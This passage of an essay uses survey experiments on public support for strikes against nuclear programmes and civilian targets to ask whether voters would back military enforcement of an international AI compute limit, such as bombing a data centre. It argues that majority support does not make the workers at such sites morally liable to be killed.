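Experiments about nuclear weapons are more informative about public support for force. In a study published in 2013, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked people in Britain and the United States whether to attack its nuclear sites. In both countries, support was more than ten percentage points lower when the target was a democracy. Respondents found a democracy less threatening, which is a relevant reason to oppose an attack, but they also had stronger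 moral objections to attacking one. Voters might therefore tolerate selective enforcement of a compute limit, even though technicians in an autocracy's data centre are no more morally liable to harm than those in a democracy's.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino have tested how closely Americans follow just war principles. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), they described a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb, and about 48% still preferred it when it would kill two million civilians. In a 2019 experiment, they found that many Americans would let soldiers with a just cause go unpunished even for killing civilians. If voters reason this way about AI, a government that claims to be preventing extinction may face little pressure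 at home to spare people near its target.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran experiment in 2020 and found the public less callous. Most respondents said deliberately attacking civilians was wrong, and those who first considered the law or ethics of the attack were less willing to support it. So a treaty that requires leaders to explain publicly why a strike is lawful and proportionate might change what voters accept, as well as what leaders do.

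Public opinion affects whether enforcement is legitimate. Voters pay for it, may suffer retaliation, and can elect a government that leaves the treaty. In a 2025 statement cited by Scher and colleagues, campaigners opposed developing superintelligence without "strong public buy-in". It would be odd to require public support for building AI but not for going to war over it.

A majority can be wrong about whether an attack is justified. About seven in ten Americans supported the invasion of Iraq when it began, and many of them wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Polls of Americans also leave out the people an American strike would put in most danger. Even overwhelming public support for bombing a Chinese data centre would not make its workers morally liable to be killed.
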